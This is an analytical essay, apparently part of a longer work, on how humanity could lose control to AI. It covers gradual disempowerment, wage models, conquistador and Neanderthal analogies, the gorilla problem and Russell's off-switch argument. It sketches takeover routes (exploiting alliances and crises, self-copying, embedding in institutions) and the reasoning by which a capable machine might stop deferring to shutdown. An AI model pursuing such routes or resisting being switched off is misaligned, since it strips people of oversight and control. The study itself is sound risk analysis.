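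Much therefore depends on who decides which systems get copied. In an abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend keeping the reproduction of AI under complete and centralised human control. Laboratories could also give up that control deliberately by letting AI systems choose the designs of their successors. Boudry and Friederich observe that such selection would still be guided by foresight, so it need not favour selfishness. But the foresight would be that of the AI systems, and people would no longer control the selection.

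### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if every AI system did what its user asked. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that none of these institutions has ever been able to work without people.

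In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies profit by providing it. If AI systems do the work, the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to provide what workers want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete first against other people who work with AI assistants, rather than against AI systems working alone.

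Several incentives favor replacing human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. Expecting automation can make it happen sooner. If fewer students become radiologists because they think machines will soon read X-rays, hospitals that can't find radiologists have more reason to buy the machines.

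Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be rich, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people direct 99% of spending today and AI systems direct 1%, and that human spending grows by 2% a year while AI spending grows by 10%. After a century, people would spend about seven times as much as they do now, but only 5% of the total. In the absolute case, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land and energy.

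Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas, customs and stories have needed people to remember and repeat them, which limited the harm they could do, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading whatever happened to the people who held it. A small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, users could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

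States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted productive workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and the police may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken these constraints by generating tax revenue, carrying out surveillance and policing, and drafting laws so complicated that citizens need another AI system to interpret them. People might keep voting throughout, as they do in the hypothetical society around 2049 that *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes.

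Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, a company that makes large profits by replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying for weaker regulation and on advertisements that make AI colleagues and companions seem normal. It can then automate more, while its former employees have less money to oppose it. Attempts to repair the damage can also backfire. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it more power over what they read.

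*Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that the process starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on politics as evidence. But a factory owner can replace workers with machines without any prior change in values, so it seems more likely that the process could start in any of the three areas.

### What people could earn

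Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour and does four times as much work as a person. An employer can buy the equivalent of an hour of human work from it for $2 ÷ 4 = $0.50. If such systems are in unlimited supply, nobody need pay a person more than $0.50 an hour for the same work. More generally, if *c* is the price of an hour of AI time and *k* is the number of hours a person would need to do the same work, then

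highest wage = *c* / *k*.

People will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of useful work, but this doesn't guarantee that the work will pay for food and rent. Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour to run and can do the work of 100 bookkeepers or four gardeners. Human wages then can't exceed $0.02 an hour for bookkeeping or $0.50 for gardening. People have a comparative advantage in gardening, although the AI is better at that too, and the economy produces more if they garden than if they do nothing. But work can be useful and still be worth less than the worker's upkeep, which is why farmers stopped keeping working horses. Cheap AI might make many goods so inexpensive that $0.50 would buy a lot, but it could not do the same for land.

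Scarce computing power would change the result. If there are too few AI systems to meet demand, their owners will rent them to the highest bidder. Suppose chip designers will pay $400 an hour for a system that costs $2 an hour to run. A gardening company must then pay $400 too. If the system does four hours of human work in an hour, the company pays $100 for each hour of work it replaces, so a gardener could earn up to $100 an hour. This protects wages only while AI remains scarce, and the gap between $2 and $400 gives companies a strong reason to build more chips and power stations.

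The ceiling does not apply where customers specifically want a human being, as they may when they choose a nurse, a priest or a singer. These workers' pay would depend on how many others competed for the same jobs and how much money their customers had. If most people had lost their wages, the customers with money would mainly be people who owned assets. Demand for human company might also fall, since chatbots already offer a kind of patience and affection that many people find hard to get from others.

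Formal models give different answers depending on how easily they allow AI to replace labour. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero once AGI fully replaces human workers, but its equation doesn't show this. In the equation, AGI labour raises the productivity of human labour, and under the usual assumption of diminishing returns, the human wage rises as the number of human workers shrinks towards zero. The predicted fall to zero comes from a separate assumption that employers will switch to machines.

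*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) distinguishes the wage from labour's share of total income. Let σ measure how easily AI can replace labour, and let α be the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. More AI reduces labour's share if σ is greater than 1, but it reduces the wage only if σ is greater than 1/α. If α is one third and σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages while reducing labour's share. In the $0.50 example, the machine is a perfect substitute for the person, so σ is far above both thresholds.

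Rich countries appear to have been in the middle range. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation should still raise wages in all twelve countries they studied. But in their model, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation beyond that point lowers them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Decades of rising wages are therefore not good evidence that wages would avoid a collapse if AI could do nearly every job.

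Workers could also move into building AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), once AI is productive enough, all the workers it can replace move from ordinary production to the AI sector. This helps them only as long as AI cannot do the new jobs too.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

People could lose their wages and still own the machines. A person with enough shares in AI companies could live on the dividends, and would not need to understand the business to control it. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A shareholder who knows nothing about purchasing remains in control if she can tell whether the company is doing well and can replace the manager if it is not.

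Owners would find it difficult to oversee an AI manager if only another AI system could assess its work. An owner who insisted on understanding each major decision would be slower than competitors who did not, and might lose the business to them. Ownership also depends on courts and police that will enforce it. Because most people own very little, an arrangement that kept owners in charge would still leave most of humanity without much influence.

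The state could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would deal with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shift the burden onto the state. Governments now depend on their citizens for money, which gives citizens influence over them. Redistribution on this scale would make citizens dependent on the government.

The nearest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and need little from their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That describes Saudi Arabia poorly, since the state has spent heavily on its citizens while giving them little say in politics. But a comfortable population without political power is what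 relative disempowerment would look like. Norway is a stronger counterexample, as it has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This supports the paper's recommendation that governments should tax AI early, before they stop needing their citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society heading for disaster without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce backlash, political movements and conflict. He cites a historian's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decline to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

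This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason for confidence, because the usual forms of resistance work by withholding something that others need. A strike is effective if the employer cannot manage without the workers, and a protest is more dangerous to a government if its soldiers might change sides. A country that kept people in its factories and army might also fall behind rivals that did not. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while institutions still needed people. But if wages rise before they collapse, many people would be doing well at that stage and might see no reason to resist.

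## Peoples displaced by other peoples

Human societies have often lost control of their land and future to other societies, sometimes to a much smaller group of newcomers. Some writers who expect AI to take control cite these conquests as precedents.

A historical analogy can show that a kind of event is possible and how it happens, but not how likely it is for AI. Suppose 40 small expeditions attacked large states and four won. Someone who studied only those four would learn how a small force can win, but not that nine in ten failed. Even the true success rate of 10% would apply to AI only if AI resembled the expeditions in the factors that decided who won.

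How relevant each case is to AI therefore depends on whether AI shares the feature that caused the displacement. A case in which an army won by exploiting its enemies' quarrels is relevant to the extent that AI could exploit ours. But if the army won because its enemies were dying of an infection its soldiers happened to carry, the case shows little about an AI system that can't spread disease.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

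In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo relies on three conquests that began within thirty years of one another.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there Cortés won over peoples who resented Aztec rule. He entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out with heavy losses, and he took refuge in Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs and his most important ally. He began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous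 warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, after an epidemic and during a civil war. He arranged to meet the emperor, Atahualpa, then killed his attendants and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. He then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The conquerors also fought each other and did not control the whole region until 1572.

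Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Like Cortés and Pizarro, he depended on local allies. He had more support from home than they did, but he had no help from plague or civil war. He also wanted only harbours and fortresses, not whole empires. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals. Kokotajlo is therefore generous in considering the plan complete by 1513.

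### How small an advantage could be enough

Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against a simple model of takeover, in which an AI system would start in a laboratory with almost no money or weapons and so would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he proposes that military takeover depends largely on convincing people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have to fight everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and people tend to back whichever leader they expect others to back. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would pass 100,000 after eight victories.

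Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these conquests but not enough to explain them. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The Spaniards also came close to destruction several times. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left.

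He guesses that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of such encounters. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts around Africa. Atahualpa's followers apparently did not expect a visitor with 168 soldiers to kidnap their emperor in front of his army.

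Kokotajlo infers from this that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite having few resources, little local knowledge, infighting, and only a moderate lead in technology and cunning. An AI system might then need no technology more exotic than better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. The war could also be between human factions. A faction with AI advisers might defeat one without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to suppress those who did not. Kokotajlo claims only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes suppose.

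The conquistadors' advantage in experience doesn't carry over well to AI, since no AI system has ever conquered anything. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefit, but the three cases are no evidence for that, because the conquistadors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. The people responsible for controlling AI also have a warning that Atahualpa lacked, because they can read about what happened to him.

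### Disease, disorder and allies

Several readers of the essay, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which people there had no immunity. In the 1520s an epidemic, possibly of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and the succession struggle became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened the city before the siege. In Africa, by contrast, people had long lived with Old World diseases, while malaria killed European newcomers, and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

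Kokotajlo replied that if an epidemic kills nine people in ten, an invader who was outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one, so most of the puzzle remains. Barnett answered that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command collapses. He is probably right, since armies also need commanders and food. But 90% is an estimate of the loss over many decades and repeated epidemics. The first outbreaks killed a smaller share, and Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs.

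Kokotajlo at first conceded part of the objection and added to his essay the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three history books, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, one book he had turned to was a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Its author was William Prescott, whose way of telling the story many historians now reject.

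Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquests. He thinks scholars have spent most of five centuries on a misleading question: how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. They inherited it from the conquistadors, who had every reason to exaggerate their own part. More recent historians ask why so many different groups fought on the same side. One of them, Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to them.

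Matthew Restall goes further in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He reports that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. He also denies that the empires fell with stunning speed. According to a summary by ICT, an Indigenous news organisation, he attributes the Aztecs' fall to a combination of disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel.

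Kokotajlo's own figures support the emphasis on allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attacking army, and the two sides may have been about the same size. It is therefore misleading to describe the war as the 500 men who landed against an empire of millions.

The popular explanation that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods has little support. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), traces it to early writers such as Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, who published his account in 1552 without ever having visited the Americas. Kokotajlo also rejects the story, but it still appears in discussions of AI, usually to suggest that people would submit to a machine out of awe.

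After the historians' corrections, Kokotajlo still has something to explain, because Tlaxcala supplied far more of the army than Spain did, yet Mexico became a Spanish colony and not a Tlaxcalan empire. Part of the explanation is that after 1521 ships kept bringing more Spaniards and epidemics kept killing Indigenous people, including Spain's allies. Kokotajlo allows that people may have listened to Cortés and Pizarro only because they claimed to represent a powerful state. Because the two men were the advance party of a large society, their conquests are weak evidence about what a small force could do alone.

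Of these causes, alliances are the most likely to recur with AI. States and companies already use AI against their rivals, and one that was losing might accept an AI system's help on terms it would otherwise refuse, much as Tlaxcala did with the Spanish. Disorder would make such offers more tempting, and wars and crises are common enough that an AI system could wait for one. If an AI system could copy itself onto more computers, it could also have reinforcements of a kind. It might be able to design a pathogen too, but the evidence for that has to come from biology and tests of AI systems, because the epidemics of the 1520s show only how much damage a new disease can do.

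### What say the displaced had

People can consent to each step in a process without consenting to its outcome. The Tlaxcalans had reasons to agree to their alliance with Spain. The war destroyed their chief enemy, and Spain later gave them privileges that other Indigenous peoples lacked. But nobody asked them to agree to three centuries of Spanish rule, and the Spaniards eventually broke the treaties they had made with their allies.

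Spain had a formal way of asking people to submit. In 1513 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted the Requerimiento, or "requirement", for conquistadors to read aloud before they attacked. According to the text, God had placed Saint Peter over all humanity, and a later pope had given the listeners' lands to the Spanish monarchs. The listeners had to accept the Church and the monarchs as their superiors. The Spaniards promised that if they did, they could keep their families and land and would not be forced to become Christians. If they refused or delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and take their property, and the deaths would be the listeners' own fault. A notary certified that the reading had taken place.

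The conquistadors often read the Requerimiento in Spanish to people who knew no Spanish. Some read it to empty villages, or from ships before they landed. Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, an official who carried the text on an expedition in 1514, suggested to his commander that they put it away until they had an Indian in a cage, who could learn it at his leisure. Even a good interpreter would not have made the reading a request for consent, because the penalty for refusing was slavery. Chiefs in what is now Colombia, who apparently did understand the message, are supposed to have replied that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and the Spaniards attacked them anyway. The reading mattered to the Spaniards because it made the war lawful in their own eyes.

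The Treaty of Waitangi, between the British Crown and Māori chiefs in New Zealand, came much closer to a real agreement. More than 40 chiefs signed it on 6 February 1840, the day after a public debate, and over 500 eventually signed. Nearly all signed the Māori text, which the missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated from English overnight.

The English and Māori texts of the treaty differ on what the chiefs ceded. In the English text, they gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, they gave her *kāwanatanga*, a word that missionaries had formed from "governor", and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands, villages and treasures. A chief could reasonably have understood this to mean that he would go on ruling his own people while a British governor kept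 the settlers in order. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

A perfect translation might not have protected the Māori for long. In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori, but by 1858 the settlers were the majority. In July 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, a region whose leading chief had refused to sign the treaty, and the government then confiscated more than a million acres there. The chiefs had made their bargain while they were the stronger party, and they had no way to enforce it afterwards. People who set terms for AI while it is weak will face the same problem, unless the terms still bind it when it is strong.

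The modern standard for such decisions is free, prior and informed consent. It appears in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without such consent and an agreement on fair compensation. Other articles require states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving laws or projects that affect them.

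The declaration does not define the phrase, but UN bodies usually interpret it along these lines:

- Free: nobody obtains the consent by coercion, intimidation or manipulation.
- Prior: the request comes well before the decision, while the answer can still change it.
- Informed: people receive the relevant facts in a form they can understand.

The Requerimiento fails on every count. The Treaty of Waitangi fails mainly on the third. It also partly fails on the second, because the British governor proclaimed sovereignty over all of New Zealand in May 1840 while his agents were still collecting signatures.

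Under the declaration, a people consents through its own representative institutions, so not every member has to agree. The declaration is not legally binding, and governments dispute whether a duty to seek consent gives a people a veto over a mine or a dam. The declaration's wording on relocation is much firmer, and permanent replacement by AI would be a graver loss than relocation. A harder problem in applying the standard to AI is that the people concerned would be all of humanity, which has no institution that can consent on its behalf.

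### Where AI differs from a conquering people

The most important difference between AI and the conquistadors is that people make AI. They decide what to train it for, they can examine it before they release it, and they run the data centres and power stations it needs. This gives them a much better chance of avoiding displacement than the Aztecs had, who could not choose Cortés's aims, test him in advance or refuse to build his ships. It isn't a guarantee, since training can go wrong and competition can make developers careless.

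Having made AI also puts people at a disadvantage. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and he had to rely on interpreters. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so an AI system that turned against people would already know their languages, laws and quarrels. It also would not need to invade, because people would have put it to work inside their institutions.

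The other main difference is that the conquerors and the conquered were both human. The Spaniards needed workers and taxpayers, so they had a reason to keep people alive even while they exploited them. They also married into local noble families and made converts, and conquered people could learn Spanish and use Spanish courts. Aztec, Inca and Māori communities lost power and a terrible number of lives, but they did not die out, and some of their descendants have recovered land or won legal recognition.

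An AI system might not need human labour or have family ties with anyone, so it might lack the motives that limited the conquerors. It would also lack some of the motives that drove them, such as a wish for farmland or slaves. The conquests show how one group can take power from another, but these differences make them a poor guide to how machines would treat people afterwards.

### Whether to argue from precedents at all

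Barnett, who raised the objection about disease, later argued that people should largely stop arguing about AI by analogy. He accepts that an analogy can explain a new idea or describe how somebody pictures the future, but he objects that listeners mistake it for evidence. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which might maul its owner as an adult however kindly it was treated. Barnett asks why AI should be compared to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that good treatment might fail, but gives no reason to think that good treatment will fail.

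Barnett himself expects AI systems to develop inside human society, learn from human culture and fill jobs that people designed, while customers and regulators watch them. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that such an extrapolation also depends on intuition, and that its assumptions are harder to see than those of an open comparison. This is a fair objection to his forecast, but it does not answer his charge that people pick analogies to suit their conclusions.

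In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist James Miller (2026) argues that people can easily dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fantasy because it has never existed. He therefore matches thirteen ways it could go wrong with cases in which something similar has already done serious harm. His many precedents for takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the British colonisation of Australia, the Norman conquest of England and the European partition of Africa. He grants that superintelligence will not repeat any of them exactly, but he thinks that in all of them a weaker party let a stronger one inside its defences, handed over important powers, and trusted rules or shared interests to restrain it.

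Miller's list shows that one people has displaced another many times, but not how often the weaker party kept its independence. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Japan adopted Western weapons and industry in the nineteenth century and became a great power. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico. Miller has agreed that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

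Barnett says that anyone who wants to use history as evidence should collect all the relevant cases, which forecasters call a reference class, and count the outcomes. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathers several reference classes for AI, while acknowledging that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The count depends on which cases are included. AI arguably belongs both with contacts between strong and weak societies, which would give a high rate of displacement, and with inventions that escaped their inventors' control, which would presumably give a very low one.

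The British East India Company may be the closest fit among Miller's examples. It started as a trading firm, then acquired an army, won battles and alliances, and gained the right to collect taxes, until it governed much of India. AI could gain power in a similar way if people kept giving it functions that a government depends on. The British state, which had chartered the Company, brought it under control by taking away its territory in 1858, but the Indians it had ruled did not regain their independence until 1947. With AI, people would be both the creators and the ruled.

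## Neanderthals, gorillas and horses

The conquistadors and the people they conquered were the same species, so writers looking for a closer parallel to machines replacing people often turn to Neanderthals, gorillas or working horses. As with the conquests, each comparison holds only to the extent that the causes of the loss resemble what AI could do.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals originated in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago. Modern humans had spread across the continent by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. The timing suggests that modern humans had something to do with it, but researchers disagree about what. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, more than one of which could be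 true:

- Competition: modern humans hunted better, ate a wider range of foods or organised themselves better, and so took the food and the land.
- Small populations: Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, where inbreeding, a shortage of mates or a run of bad luck with births could be fatal.
- Environment: the climate changed too sharply for them, or modern humans brought new diseases.
- Absorption: Neanderthals had children with modern humans until no separate population remained.

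The Neanderthals are a precedent for a more capable rival driving out a less capable one only if competition with modern humans caused their disappearance, and the evidence for that is indirect. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two groups, though the presence of modern humans could have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. This argument relies on the ecological principle that two species living in the same way cannot share a uniform environment forever. The principle doesn't imply that the more intelligent species wins, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours.

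The case for small populations has grown stronger. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compares 59 Neanderthal sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals in the sample belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Neanderthals had apparently retreated to southwestern France during a cold period and then spread out again, with much less genetic variety than before. Their breeding population began to fall rapidly about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. But modern humans were arriving in Europe around then, so competition could explain the decline as well as bad luck could.

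*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* cites estimates of the Neanderthal population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. A few bad decades might have wiped out 5,000 people in scattered bands, but it would have taken something more severe to wipe out 150,000. Researchers also disagree about whether changes in climate reduced the territory suitable for Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe* describes suitable territory that held steady or grew while the population shrank, and suggests that groups became stranded in places where conditions were getting worse. Fotiadou and colleagues find that the suitable range generally shrank, with a low point about 65,000 years ago.

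Absorption can happen without a disaster or an advantage on either side. Suppose a band has 20 breeding adults, and once every 200 years a modern human takes the place of one of them. Each arrival leaves 95% of the band's remaining Neanderthal ancestry, so after *n* arrivals the share is 0.95ⁿ. After 90 arrivals, or 18,000 years, it is about 1%. Amadei and his co-authors work out a fuller version, in which small, repeated immigrations replace nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. They assume modern humans were so numerous that Neanderthals who joined them made no difference to the larger population.

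The two groups overlapped in Europe for only about 5,000 years, which leaves little time for this model to work. Amadei and colleagues can point to much earlier contact, since modern human genes had reached Neanderthals by 200,000 years ago. The genetic evidence is a harder problem. Mateja Hajdinjak and other geneticists sequenced five late Neanderthals in 2018 and found no sign of recent modern human ancestry. If absorption was the main cause, some of the last Neanderthals should have had detectable modern human ancestry. Absorption probably contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

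### Whether Neanderthals live on in us

Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get roughly 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and people in Africa usually have less. Different people carry different pieces. In 2014 the geneticists Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome by combining fragments from several hundred living people.

Nobody has lived as a Neanderthal for some 39,000 years, and whatever languages and customs they had are gone. Much of their DNA survives in living people. If six billion people are each 1.5% Neanderthal, together they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 90 million Neanderthals, at least 600 times as many as ever seem to have been alive at once. The Neanderthals have done extremely well by this measure, but it would be odd to congratulate them on it. In a reply to a forum post by kpurens about extinction and AI,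 one commenter remarks that "Neanderthals aren't exactly thriving as autonomous life-forms" and that people merely carry their ghosts around in their chromosomes.

It seems right to say that Neanderthals were replaced, even though they have descendants, and the small share of our DNA that comes from them is only part of the reason. A person gets about as much DNA, 1.6% on average, from an ancestor six generations back, and a family can continue through descendants who have very little of any one ancestor's DNA. It continues because each generation brings up the next and passes on a name, a farm or a way of doing things. As far as anyone can tell, Neanderthals passed on almost nothing of that kind to us.

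The Neanderthal case is therefore a warning about transformation. If people merged with machines a little at a time, their descendants might keep so little of human life that it would be misleading to call them a continuation of humanity. No single step need look like the end. A Neanderthal who started a family with a modern human had no way of knowing the combined effect of thousands of such families.

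Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. If Neanderthals had disappeared only through absorption into modern human populations, going extinct might have harmed no one, in which case an equivalence theorist would have nothing to regret. A further-loss theorist could still regret that Neanderthals no longer exist, if they had anything of value that modern humans lacked.

### The gorilla problem

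The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

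Hardly anyone wants gorillas to suffer, but people have cleared their forests for farmland and timber and hunted them for meat, mostly without thinking of them as rivals. The number of mountain gorillas has risen to over 1,000 because governments and charities protect the parks where they live. Gorillas in those parks choose where to feed and sleep, but they have no influence over whether the parks will exist in twenty years.

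The gorilla comparison illustrates disempowerment well and shows that it needs no malice, but it is weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings control. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly uncommon and posed little danger to gorillas, even though their brains were already about the size of ours. People became a threat by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations, until a farmer of ordinary ability could clear a forest with methods that no individual could have invented. An AI system might acquire much of that knowledge at once, as language models partly do already, but it would still need time to build factories or win allies.

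### Whether the less intelligent can keep control

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has generalized the gorilla problem. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he said there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a great deal of evolution to produce.

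There are other exceptions. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it can spread by making a dog bite. The cleverest people often work for others. The American government employed many of the world's best physicists to build the atomic bomb, and in 1954 it revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed their laboratory.

These cases show that control can come from something other than outwitting the other party, such as the law or influence over their behaviour. But they are less reassuring than they seem. The virus triggers a few fixed behaviours and could not direct a dog towards anything new. Oppenheimer was one man facing a state that employed thousands of clever people, and the gap in intelligence between him and his supervisors was far smaller than the gap between people and gorillas.

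The baby is the most instructive exception. Its mother cares about it, so she uses her intelligence for its benefit. In 2025 Hinton suggested that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. That might keep people alive and well, but a caring mother still decides how to bring up her baby. Adults in the baby's position would be disempowered, however much the AI cared about them.

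### What gorillas could not do

Gorillas did not design humans or even produce them by accident, since both descend from a common ancestor that was neither gorilla nor human. Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School, writing in the Taipei Times in 2024, notes that people would be creating their rival by design. He concludes that the future of AI is up to humans.

Russell's proposal depends on this difference. He wants developers to build machines that aim only to achieve what people want, are uncertain what that is, and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. He argues that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

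Suppose the machine gives a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets people decide, and they stop the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore serves people better by letting them switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal, like the theorem prover described earlier, would not have this reason to let people decide.

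The argument weakens as the machine learns. Suppose people misjudge the plan with probability *e*, approving it when it is bad or stopping it when it is good. Letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than 2 as long as they are wrong less than 40% of the time. Once the machine is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and letting people decide is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should defer only if people are wrong less than 1% of the time. In general, the machine has a reason to defer only while people make mistakes less often than it does, and a much more intelligent machine might expect that to be rare.

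Developers would also have to succeed in giving the machine Russell's goal. The gorilla comparison gives no evidence of how likely that is, because gorillas never tried to give humans a goal.

### The rise and fall of the working horse

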